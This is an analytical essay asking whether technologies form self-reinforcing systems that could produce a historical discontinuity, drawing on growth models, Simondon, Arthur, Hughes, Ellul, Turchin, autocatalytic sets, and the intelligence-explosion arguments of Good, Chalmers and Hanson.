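# Can Accumulating Technologies Produce a Self-Reinforcing Discontinuity?

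## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technical progress breaks the pattern of human history. This use of the word goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, that they had discussed how technology and the human way of life kept changing at a growing pace. He wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

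The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A curve that rises to infinity has a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole. Ulam did not explain whether he and von Neumann meant the term in its technical sense.

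The remark combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that technologies form systems. Most technology is cumulative, meaning that it builds on earlier technology and each advance expands what people can make next. Calling a set of technologies a system adds the claim that the set can have an emergent property, which is a property of the whole that none of its parts has alone. The second claim is that such a system is self-reinforcing, so that its output raises its later rate of output. The third is that this speed-up ends in a discontinuity, an abrupt departure from the earlier course.

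The three need not occur together. Cars, roads and refineries form a system, since each is of little use without the others, but that dependence does not make invention faster. Savings at compound interest reinforce themselves without ever producing a break. A break can also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a "linear takeover", an idea he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence climbs at a steady pace from far below the human level. Observers in this scenario hardly notice the early gains, and then the machines pass through the narrow human range and beyond it. I. J. Good's 1965 argument, in which a machine that surpasses people at designing machines goes on to design better ones, concerns a single line of machines and does not depend on any wider system of technologies.

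### Four senses of discontinuity

The claim about a discontinuity is the hardest to make precise, because the word has at least four senses in this literature, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest meaning of "discontinuity" is a jump above trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searches the history of technology for abrupt advances and measures each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. A technology that jumps on one measure may not jump on another. Nuclear weapons brought no clear advance in the cost-effectiveness of explosives,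 though the evidence on cost is weak.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend one assumes past progress followed. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic nineteenth-century steamship, is around 400 years ahead of the trend in British warships if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. It is only 11 or 13 years early if one assumes ship size was following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, because that trend already predicts much faster growth.

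A growth regime is a long period in which growth follows one pattern, such as a roughly constant doubling time, and a new regime is a lasting change in that pace. For example, AI Impacts found that the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, which raises growth over two centuries from almost fourfold to about twenty-five-fold. A jump and a new regime can also occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

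A finite-time singularity is a date at which the quantity in a model becomes infinite. The best-known example comes from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted world population to a hyperbola. The curve reached infinity in 2026, as Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Actual population departed from the curve around 1970, and the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. Hardly anyone believes in literal infinities. Sandberg compares them to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limit of the theory's range, and he thinks a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, whatever it does at its final date. On that reading, a finite-time singularity implies that growth will stop following the equation before that date, but the equation doesn't determine whether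 a collapse, a slowdown or a new regime will follow.

Last, there is a new form of organisation. When single cells joined into multicellular bodies, the cells specialised and came to depend on the larger organism. The cybernetician Valentin Turchin called this kind of event a metasystem transition, in which several systems become parts of a higher-order system with a new level of control over them. At first that control does little more than coordinate the parts, but it grows more effective as they specialise. The idea does not involve a growth curve, and Sandberg points out that it is largely qualitative. Without a detailed model of the parts, nobody can say exactly when the transition has taken place.

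### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, typically because its doubling times shrink. The table below shows three quantities that start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. In the exponential column, every doubling takes ten years. In the next column, the second doubling takes 10/2 years, the third 10/3, the fourth 10/4, and so on. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The brackets give the year in which the quantity reaches each size.

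| Size reached | Exponential | Super-exponential without a final date | Super-exponential with a finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years (year 10) | 10 years (year 10) | 10 years (year 10) |
| 4 | 10 years (year 20) | 5 years (year 15) | 5 years (year 15) |
| 8 | 10 years (year 30) | 3.3 years (year 18.3) | 2.5 years (year 17.5) |
| 16 | 10 years (year 40) | 2.5 years (year 20.8) | 1.25 years (year 18.75) |
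| 1,024 | 10 years (year 100) | 1 year (year 29.3) | 7 days (year 19.98) |

In the last column the doubling times add up to 20 years, so the quantity passes every finite size within 20 years. In the column beside it the doubling times also keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the quantity stays finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough for a finite-time singularity. Sandberg makes this point about the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, arguing that if new technology shortens the doubling time of technology, the outcome depends on exactly how much. The two super-exponential columns are nearly the same over the first two or three doublings, so they are hard to tell apart in short or noisy records.

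The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. Growth from 1 to 2 to 3 is steady in absolute terms, while growth from 1 to 2 to 4 is steady in relative terms, since each step doubles the total. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense. In Thorstad's examples, a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a hyperbolic model that he takes from Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The claim of self-reinforcement thus has a weak form, which ordinary compound growth satisfies, and a strong form, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Only the strong form leads towards a finite-time singularity, and Thorstad insists that even then the rise must last. The growth rate of world population,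 for example, rose for a long time and then stopped rising.

### What writers have meant by "singularity"

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature and picked out those that concern the growth of technological or cognitive capability.

| Meaning | What happens | About growth, for Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
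| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear | No |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | No |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | No |
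| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Growth that had been speeding up begins to slow down | To some extent |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | No |

Growth is a broader notion than compounding. Of the meanings, only self-improving technology directly refers to feedback from technology to technology, and the intelligence explosion is the special case in which the technology is a mind. Accelerating change describes a pattern without specifying its cause. Compounding can end in a crisis (the complexity disaster) or by levelling off (the inflexion point). Superintelligence and unpredictability could arrive without compounding, for instance through a single lucky discovery. Phase transition is outside Sandberg's growth group, but it is relevant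 to the claim about a break because it is another name for the new form of organisation. Sandberg also leaves infinite progress out of the group, but he applies the label to several of the growth models he reviews because sufficiently strong feedback in the equations produces it.

Writers often combine several of these meanings, which are not always consistent with one another. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity thinking into three schools and observed that their core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who expects smooth exponential growth to continue through the arrival of self-improving machines cannot also hold that their arrival will disrupt that growth.

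Eden (2010) asked a philosophy and computing conference what, if anything, is accelerating, and whether a singularity resembles a phase transition or a long historical wave. Two years later, Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea. They found that accounts of the singularity disagree about its causes, its timescale and even whether it is an event or a period, but that all include acceleration and discontinuity. They treated these two features as necessary and sufficient for a text to count as being about a technological singularity. Because something must be accelerating, Thorstad restates their test in three parts: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a discontinuity in human history that this growth leads to.

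The choice of quantity matters a good deal. Eden and colleagues list several candidates, including computations per second per dollar, the total output of goods and services, and the rate at which a system uses energy relative to its mass. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams suggested measuring technical progress by the amount of coal that society burned, which was sensible in the age of steam but is a poor measure in the age of computing. A later essay of his drew history as a curve that climbs towards a vertical line, and he expected the curve to reach that line by about 2025.

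A quantity can also accelerate for decades without causing a discontinuity. Cheaper computation does not amount to a discontinuity in human history unless a further argument connects the two, and singularity writers omit that argument more often than any other step. The three-part form also does not include the claim that technologies form systems. It applies to any quantity, whether that quantity describes one machine or the whole economy, so the claim about systems needs a separate defence.

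### Which evidence bears on which claim

Whether technologies form systems depends partly on how "system" is defined. Once that is settled, which technologies depend on which is an empirical question, and researchers can trace the links through patents and other records of invention. Models of invention by combination can show that a whole can behave differently from its parts, but none of this shows that technological change is accelerating.

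The decisive test of self-reinforcement is whether more technology raises the later rate of progress while outside inputs, above all human labour, stay fixed. Mathematical growth models show what follows from a feedback of a given strength, but that strength still has to be measured. Experiments and simulations can vary the feedback deliberately, in settings far simpler than the real world. Long-run series of population and output cover the real world and can show acceleration, but many things changed at once, so the series alone cannot identify the cause. Records of research effort come closer, because they show whether each advance takes more effort than the last. Measurements of AI systems that help with AI research capture one particular loop directly, though over a few years at most.

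The evidence needed to show a break depends on which sense of the word is meant. A jump is visible in the record of a single technology, while identifying a new regime requires a long data series from both before and after the change. No series can record an infinite value, so the best possible evidence for a finite-time singularity is data that fit a curve of the right shape until the fit fails. The only evidence for a new form of organisation is comparison with earlier cases, such as multicellular life.

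Historical data are less useful for some versions of the question than their frequent use suggests. Fitting a curve to the past assumes that the process is already under way, but an intelligence explosion would begin only once the right kind of machine existed. Sandberg therefore doubts that historical data can support or refute one. He is warier still of curves through "milestones" or "paradigm shifts", because recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic, and an author can easily pick the ones that suit. One such formula, which converges on 2053, rests on five data points. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled a list of evolutionary turning points and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replotted the same list and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

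## When a set of technologies counts as one system

People call almost any collection a system, so calling a set of technologies a system means little without tests that some sets would fail. A set passes the parts test if the whole has a property or power that none of its members has alone. It passes the context test if its members depend on one another more than on their surroundings.

To pass the parts test, a set must have a property that comes from the way its members interact. A heap of bricks weighs more than any one brick, but that doesn't count, because the bricks weigh the same however anyone stacks them. An arch made of the same bricks can carry a roof, but only in the right arrangement. The context test is a matter of degree. A toaster relies on the power station far more than on the kettle beside it, so the power station, the wires and the appliances together make a better system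 than the contents of a kitchen.

### Weak and strong emergence

A property that passes the parts test is called emergent. An "emerging technology", however, is usually one that is new, uncertain and gaining prominence. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) distinguishes this meaning from the one in complex systems theory, which it traces to G. H. Lewes. In 1875, Lewes used "emergent" to describe effects of chemical reactions that nobody could trace step by step to the ingredients.

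Philosophers divide the theoretical meaning further. Mark Bedau (1997) called a property weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts and their interactions only by simulating them. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and often the only way to learn what a starting pattern will do is to run it. David Chalmers (2006) reserved the term "strong emergence" for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle, and he thought consciousness was the only clear case.

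Compounding technology requires weak emergence at most. A speed-up that appears only when several technologies interact would matter just as much even if someone who knew all the technologies and their links could have calculated it in advance. Strong emergence would make the case for compounding harder to support, because no model built from the parts could reproduce the effect. Some properties of systems are not even weakly emergent, because a short calculation can find them.

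Rotolo and colleagues also question whether complexity theory applies to machines. They argue that many engineered systems are complicated but not complex, because designers build them for a purpose and they don't reorganise themselves when their surroundings change. This objection is fair for a bridge or a gearbox. It is weaker against claims about a whole industry, which does reorganise itself, though largely because the people in it adapt.

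### Simondon: unity inside one machine

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon studied unity at the smallest scale, within a single machine. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) he described "concretization", the process by which a machine's parts each take on several functions and come to depend on one another. He called an early petrol engine abstract, and later ones more concrete, because in the early engine each part does one job at its moment in the cycle and, ideally, has no other effect on the rest.

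His best example is the air-cooled cylinder head. On the first engines, the cooling fins were added to a plain cylindrical shape and only shed heat. On later engines, the fins also act as ribs that keep the head from bending under the pressure of the gas. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of equal stiffness, and heat passes through thin metal more easily, so the stiffening improves the cooling. The ribbed head passes the parts test because neither a bare head nor a loose set of fins has its combination of lightness, stiffness and cooling. It also passes the context test, because sawing off the fins would make the head deform as well as run hotter.

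Simondon found the same pattern in radio valves. In a triode, electrons flow from a cathode to an anode, and a grid between them controls the flow. Unwanted electrical coupling between the grid and the anode could make the valve oscillate by itself, so engineers put a screen between the two. The screen only worked at an intermediate voltage, where it also accelerated the electrons, and amplification rose from 30–50 times to about 200 times. The engineers had added the screen as a shield, and the extra gain came from its interaction with the other parts. The new valve had a different fault, because electrons knocked out of the anode flew back to the screen. In 1926 Bernard Tellegen, a scientist at Philips, fixed this with a third grid.

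Simondon concluded from such cases that major progress comes in leaps, when a rearrangement turns an obstacle into a working part, with long stretches of small improvements in between. Each leap is a new form of organisation inside one device and need not be a jump above trend. In the valve's history, each solution exposed the next problem, but Simondon's account does not imply that each solution will arrive sooner than the last.

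De Vries (2008), in *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, explains that Simondon distinguished elements (parts of devices), individuals (whole devices) and ensembles (devices working together). An element can only function inside something larger. An individual, such as a windmill, is complete in itself but still needs wind or some other outside condition. An ensemble depends least on its context because it can create the conditions it requires. It would therefore pass the context test strongly, but de Vries points out that Simondon's examples of concretization all concern parts of devices. These examples show convincingly that an engine is one system, but they leave open whether an engine, a mine and a foundry together form one.

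### Arthur: components and domains

The Santa Fe Institute's *The Nature of Technology* summarises the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that inventors combine existing technologies into new ones, which then become building blocks for further technologies. Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* also uses the triode as an example. Combined with other standard parts, the triode made radio transmitters and receivers possible, and these led to broadcasting. In a slightly different circuit it worked as a switch. Switches could be combined into logic circuits, which helped to make early computers. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak also simulated this kind of growth with digital circuits.

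A single device easily passes both tests. A radio can receive speech, which none of its components can do alone, and the components are nested so tightly that changing one can force changes elsewhere. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as saying that designers must rethink the assemblies at each level to make them conform.

Arthur's larger groupings, which he calls domains, meet these tests less well. A domain is a family of technologies, such as electronics or photonics, that draws on related natural effects. He likened it to a toolbox, which does no job of its own. A domain allows more combinations than any one component, so it passes the parts test, but only weakly. Two components can belong to the same domain without either needing the other, and the context test requires such a need.

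The largest grouping is technology as a whole, which the Santa Fe page describes as creating "itself from itself", as a coral reef does through the activity of small organisms. Arthur's evidence is that all technologies descend from earlier ones. This shows that technology is cumulative, but a technology may no longer depend on its ancestors. Today's computers descend from machines full of valves and would work just as well if every remaining valve disappeared. To show that technology is a system, one would have to find out which technologies would fail, or get worse, if others stopped working now.

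### Hughes and Perez: large systems and clusters

The American historian Thomas Hughes asked that question about electric power in *Networks of Power* (1983), which covers electrification in Western societies from 1880 to 1930. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), the book draws out the social and political influences on the technology. In a later essay, excerpted in a page of reading notes on Fandom, he counted organisations, research programmes, laws and natural resources as components alongside the hardware. If one component disappears or changes, the others change accordingly.

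That is close to a definition of mutual dependence, so Hughes's large technical systems are strong candidates on the context test. He also set a boundary for these systems, treating anything that influenced a system but lay outside its control as part of the environment. Electric lighting clearly meets the parts test, because lighting a city takes generators, cables, meters and lamps, and none of them can do it alone.

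Two of Hughes's ideas concern how such systems develop. He borrowed "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind, and used it for a lagging component that holds back the rest of a system. Early direct-current systems, for instance, could not send power cheaply over long distances, and better generators or lamps did not solve this. Inventors concentrate on the lagging component, so a system's weakest point can determine where effort goes. "Momentum" is the tendency of a large system to keep growing in the direction it has already taken, because of the equipment, skills, firms and careers invested in it. Neither idea implies that growth gets faster, since a reverse salient that persists can stop growth, and momentum sustains growth without necessarily accelerating it.

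In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technical change, described five economy-wide revolutions since the 1770s. Each was a cluster of interdependent technologies, industries and infrastructure. One combined cars, cheap oil, mass production and road networks. Such a cluster passes the parts test if it changes costs and working methods in industries that no single member could have changed alone. The context test is harder to apply. Perez's definition requires the members to be strongly interdependent and the cluster to be able to transform the rest of the economy, but the more it transforms other industries, the harder it is to tell which of them belong to the cluster.

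Each of her clusters spreads over roughly half a century, matures and gives way to the next. If she is right, interdependence produces repeated surges, but showing that the surges get closer together or larger requires a further argument.

### Ellul: a system that augments itself

In a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that technique as a whole grows by what he called self-augmentation. By "technique" he meant every rationally efficient method, including administrative and propaganda methods as well as machines. In his account, one technique makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine, and techniques also cause problems that people try to solve with more technique. Many small contributions add up without anyone directing the result.

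Ellul thought this growth was irreversible within a civilisation and followed a geometric progression. A geometric progression whose steps take equal time is ordinary exponential growth, which is self-reinforcing only in the weak sense. His argument contains no reason for the growth rate itself to keep rising.

If self-augmentation is real, it passes the parts test, since no single technique can generate the rest. The context test is harder to apply because Ellul defines technique so broadly. He includes management, schooling and persuasion, which leaves hardly anything outside technique to compare it with. The system is then independent of its context partly because the definition includes most of that context. Simondon disagreed with this whole tendency, holding that humans and machines belong together, and described people as conductors of an orchestra of machines.

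### Turchin: new levels of control

Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1999) defines Valentin Turchin's metasystem transition as a process in which some number of copies of a system S, perhaps with variations, join into a larger system S′ that has a mechanism for controlling their behaviour and production. S′ is then a metasystem, and it does something S did not, which is control the copies.

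In their computing example, a mechanical calculator has one level of control, which carries out arithmetic. A computer with a stored program has a second level, the program, which decides which operations come next. Fortran, an early programming language, added a third level, a program that translated what the user wrote into instructions for the machine.

Turchin (1977), in *The Phenomenon of Science*, read the history of production in the same way. Fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft made one implement out of two. Smelting produced the material for tools. Engines then controlled the working parts of machines, and automation controls the engines. Some of these steps can repeat. Once people knew how to make a tool for working on other tools, they could apply the principle again to the new tool. Turchin compared this to a child who learns to climb one stair and can then climb the whole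 staircase. The subsystems may also multiply after a transition, as cells did once they could cooperate in a body (Principia Cybernetica, 1996).

New levels of control pass the parts test almost by definition. It is less clear that they pass the context test, because Turchin wrote that the human hand and mind are part of any production system and that people remain its permanent moving force. Turchin and Joslyn likewise place a human user at the top of every computer's hierarchy and leave the user out only for brevity. The tools therefore depend at every level on people, who are not tools. The definition is also broad enough to allow a transition with a single subsystem, so putting a thermostat on one boiler would qualify. Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword to the book, warned that critics would ask whether readers could get a clear understanding of the term from it.

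### Autocatalytic sets

The theory of the origin of life offers a more exact idea of a set that keeps itself going. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction and survives it. In an autocatalytic set, the reactions supply their own catalysts. Stuart Kauffman introduced the concept in 1971, and Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, defines it from four ingredients:

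- X, the types of molecule;
- R, the reactions, each of which turns certain reactants into certain products;
- C, a list of pairs (x, r), each recording that molecule x can catalyse reaction r;
- F, the food set, meaning the molecules that the environment supplies.

Now take some of the reactions and call them R′. The closure of F under R′ is the food together with everything that one can make from it by running those reactions repeatedly, whether or not a catalyst is present. R′ is an autocatalytic set if it contains at least one reaction and every reaction r in it meets two conditions:

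1. the closure contains at least one catalyst of r;
2. the closure contains all the reactants of r.

An autocatalytic set is technically called a reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or RAF. To find one, a program starts with all the reactions, computes the closure, deletes every reaction that breaks a condition, and repeats these steps until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining reactions form the largest autocatalytic set in the network. If no reactions remain, the network has no autocatalytic set.

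Gabora and Steel (2017), in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, carried the idea over to minds and culture. For technology, products take the place of molecules and production processes take the place of reactions. A simplified picture of coal, iron and steam in the Industrial Revolution shows how this works. Let the food set contain iron ore, underground coal, labour, furnaces and workshop tools. There are three processes:

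- **Mining:** underground coal + labour → coal at the surface. The catalyst is a steam engine, which pumps water out of the mine.
- **Smelting:** iron ore + coal → iron. The catalyst is a furnace.
- **Engine-building:** iron + labour → a steam engine. The catalysts are workshop tools.

Coal and iron are reactants here because the processes use them up, while the engine is a catalyst because it keeps pumping. Coal, then iron, then engines enter the closure, so every process has its reactants and a catalyst, and the processes together form an autocatalytic set. The set is also irreducible, meaning no smaller selection of the processes would qualify.

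Suppose engines can no longer drain mines. Mining loses its only catalyst and drops out in the first round. The closure then contains no coal, so smelting fails, and engine-building fails for lack of iron. The table shows this case and three others.

| Change | What fails first | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Engines cannot drain mines | Mining, for lack of a catalyst | Nothing |
| Nobody can build engines from iron | Mining, for lack of a catalyst | Nothing |
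| Coal cannot smelt iron, and no other fuel can | Engine-building, for lack of iron, and mining, for lack of an engine | Nothing |
| Coal cannot smelt iron, but charcoal from the food set can | Only the use of coal in smelting | Three processes in a chain, with no loop |

"Nothing" means that no autocatalytic set is left, though some work can continue. Reactions also happen slowly without a catalyst, and miners can dig shallow coal and bail out water by hand. They would have to do so at the start, since the first engine needs iron, the iron needs coal, and the coal needs an engine. Hordijk describes the same start-up problem for two molecules that catalyse each other's formation. One of the reactions has to happen without a catalyst first, and that may take a long time.

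The charcoal case matters most for compounding because it meets both conditions without any feedback. With charcoal as the fuel, people can still smelt iron, build engines and drain mines, but more coal no longer leads to more iron. An autocatalytic set must therefore be able to sustain itself from its food, but it need not contain a loop through its own products. If it does contain one, the definition doesn't specify how strong the loop is. The loop dies away if an engine takes more coal to build and run than it helps to raise. Growth models express this condition in numbers. The example above leaves out the engine's own fuel, which was a large expense for real steam engines.

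High output is not evidence of a loop either. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), an essay on the history blog ACOUP, argues that an especially complex or efficient farming economy does not seem to have been the most important factor in an industrial revolution. That fits the idea that particular links mattered more than general efficiency, though it doesn't establish which links.

### Who draws the boundary?

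Whether a set of technologies counts as one system depends on the analyst's choices. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) proves that any set of reactions that can run from its food set becomes autocatalytic under infinitely many choices of catalysts. In the coal example, human labour is in the food set and speeds up nearly everything. If the analyst lists labour as a catalyst of every process, the first condition always holds, and every group of technologies that people can make from the food set counts as autocatalytic, so the label doesn't distinguish between these groups. Analysts who look for autocatalytic structure in patent records face the same problem, since they have to use citations as a proxy for causal links.

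Other accounts also leave room to choose what counts as one system. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, examines four influential models of technological systems, including Hughes's, and combines them as tools for historical study. The models differ in what they emphasize, such as system builders, the social groups that interpret a device, or the consumers who choose it, so the same car can belong to several systems.

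This objection rules out any claim to have found the one true boundary, but it doesn't make the tests arbitrary. An analyst chooses which links to ask about, but whether a link exists is a matter of fact. Whether an engine let miners reach deeper coal doesn't depend on the analyst's choice, and removing the fins from Simondon's cylinder head would have the same effect under any philosophy of technology. Claims about a system are therefore stronger when they name a particular link and say what would go wrong without it than when they concern "technology" in general.

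### People inside the loop

In all of these cases, the technologies depend heavily on people. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes, describes large systems as networks of people and devices, arranged to work together like the parts of one huge machine. In Arthur's account people combine the components, and in Ellul's self-augmentation comes from technicians' contributions.

People and institutions can count as members of the set or as part of its surroundings, and each choice has a drawback. If they count as members, the set passes the context test much more easily, but it is then a society that uses technology, and its growth may come from a larger population or better schools. If they count as surroundings, the technologies can be named separately, but most sets will fail the context test, because a mine needs miners at least as much as it needs a pump.

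For self-reinforcement, the choice matters less than keeping track of the labour. Putting labour in the food set, as the coal example does, treats it as available without limit, but it can be a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the whole process however much the others grow. An engine that replaces a hundred men at the pumps loosens the bottleneck only if building and tending it takes fewer than a hundred. Technologies that depend on people can still speed up their own later progress, provided that each round needs less human work for the same advance. Automation therefore matters to self-reinforcement even if nobody ever builds a set of machines that runs without people.

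### When coherence slows change

Tight integration can also make a system harder to change, because the more closely its parts fit together, the fewer changes one can make to any of them separately. In Simondon's example of valves, a user could adjust the gain of the first triodes by changing the heating voltage of the cathode, but the same change would upset the characteristics of a high-gain pentode. He also noted that old car engines ran reliably in fishing boats, and that the 1910 engine could withstand overheating that would ruin one from 1956.

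At a larger scale, what Hughes calls momentum keeps a system on its existing path even when a better one is available. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends his account to mature systems and adds the three phases in its title, so a system is not guaranteed to grow or to last.

*Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System* (Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 1998) simulates how a system can get stuck. Sixteen technologies produced the same output from different mixtures of capital and labour, and each saved 1 per cent of its inputs per period. They improved together and stayed evenly spread. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then changed the rule for the extreme cases, so that capital-heavy technologies saved an extra 1 per cent per period on capital alone, and labour-heavy ones did the same on labour. After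 fifty periods the technologies had begun to separate into two clusters, and a firm in one cluster could no longer move cheaply towards the other when prices changed.

Another run added resistance to the savings, such as organised labour might offer. For an input of size x, the change per period became −0.01x + 0.001x². An input below 10 units still shrank, but more slowly, and a wider range of technologies stayed in use. When resistance was ten times stronger, at 0.01x², any input above 1 unit grew. Capital multiplied by labour equalled 10 at the start, so every technology had at least one input above 1, and production became more expensive despite technical progress.

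These results follow from simple assumptions, not from measurements of any industry. They do separate two things that the word "lock-in" tends to conflate: slower cost reduction and the loss of affordable alternatives. When six technologies in the model received a further 1 per cent saving on capital, as if from economies of scale, the alternatives became increasingly unattractive, a state termed a technological regime. The favoured technologies kept getting cheaper, and faster than before, but firms no longer had an affordable way to change to something else.

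## Arguments about tools that improve one another

The best-known argument that a technology could speed up its own improvement is about machines that design other machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He thought such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had described the mechanism in 1959 but named it only later.

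### Good's argument and the premise he left out

Good's reasoning takes only a few sentences. Here it is as a list, with the step he left unstated in italics:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
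5. *Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.*
6. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

In step 4, the machine can design a better machine because people designed it, and it is a better designer than they are. But the first four steps yield only one better machine. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that works 10 per cent faster, and the next improvement is ten times harder. The successor will need about nine years to make that improvement. Step 5 rules out this slowdown, but Good gave no reason to believe step 5.

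In Good's argument, the discontinuity is a change in the pattern of growth that begins when machines take over the designing. The argument does not require growth to become infinite in a finite time.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in a form that shows the gap. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

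Good's reasoning supports the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and the margin by which it exceeds its creator δ. If AI₁ and each later system can create a successor that is better by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. This argument depends on a *proportionality thesis*, which supplies the step missing from Good's argument by stating that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

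Chalmers explained how the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case intelligence never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If every generation instead gains 10 per cent, intelligence exceeds 100 times its starting level by the forty-ninth generation.

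He therefore weakened the thesis to require only that some type of machine can keep producing better machines of the same type for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It can use any ability, such as programming, that helps to create more of itself and also brings the abilities people care about. The choice of scale still matters, because a series that grows without limit on one scale can level off on another.

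Chalmers distinguished this process from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which machines only get faster. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years, unless physical limits intervene. The time each generation takes, which Good's argument leaves out, can therefore matter as much as the size of each improvement.

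Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He pointed out that a fairly small advantage in design ability was enough for Alan Turing to design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that proportionality would continue for dozens of further steps. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right. Chalmers's weaker thesis requires less, but he still has to show that returns hold up for long enough.

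### Hanson's UberTool

Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries (see his publications page, *papers on AI and computation*), including one by the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008, Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky over whether a self-improving machine could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their slang for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

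Hanson began with ordinary tools, saying that tool A "aids" tool B if people use A to improve B. These links can form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the loop is short and the links are strong, the tools can improve together unusually fast. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and thought that most storms soon end. By his count, at most three in human history had lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

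Hanson then imagined UberTool, a firm that finds a promising set of such tools and spends millions on improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of success.

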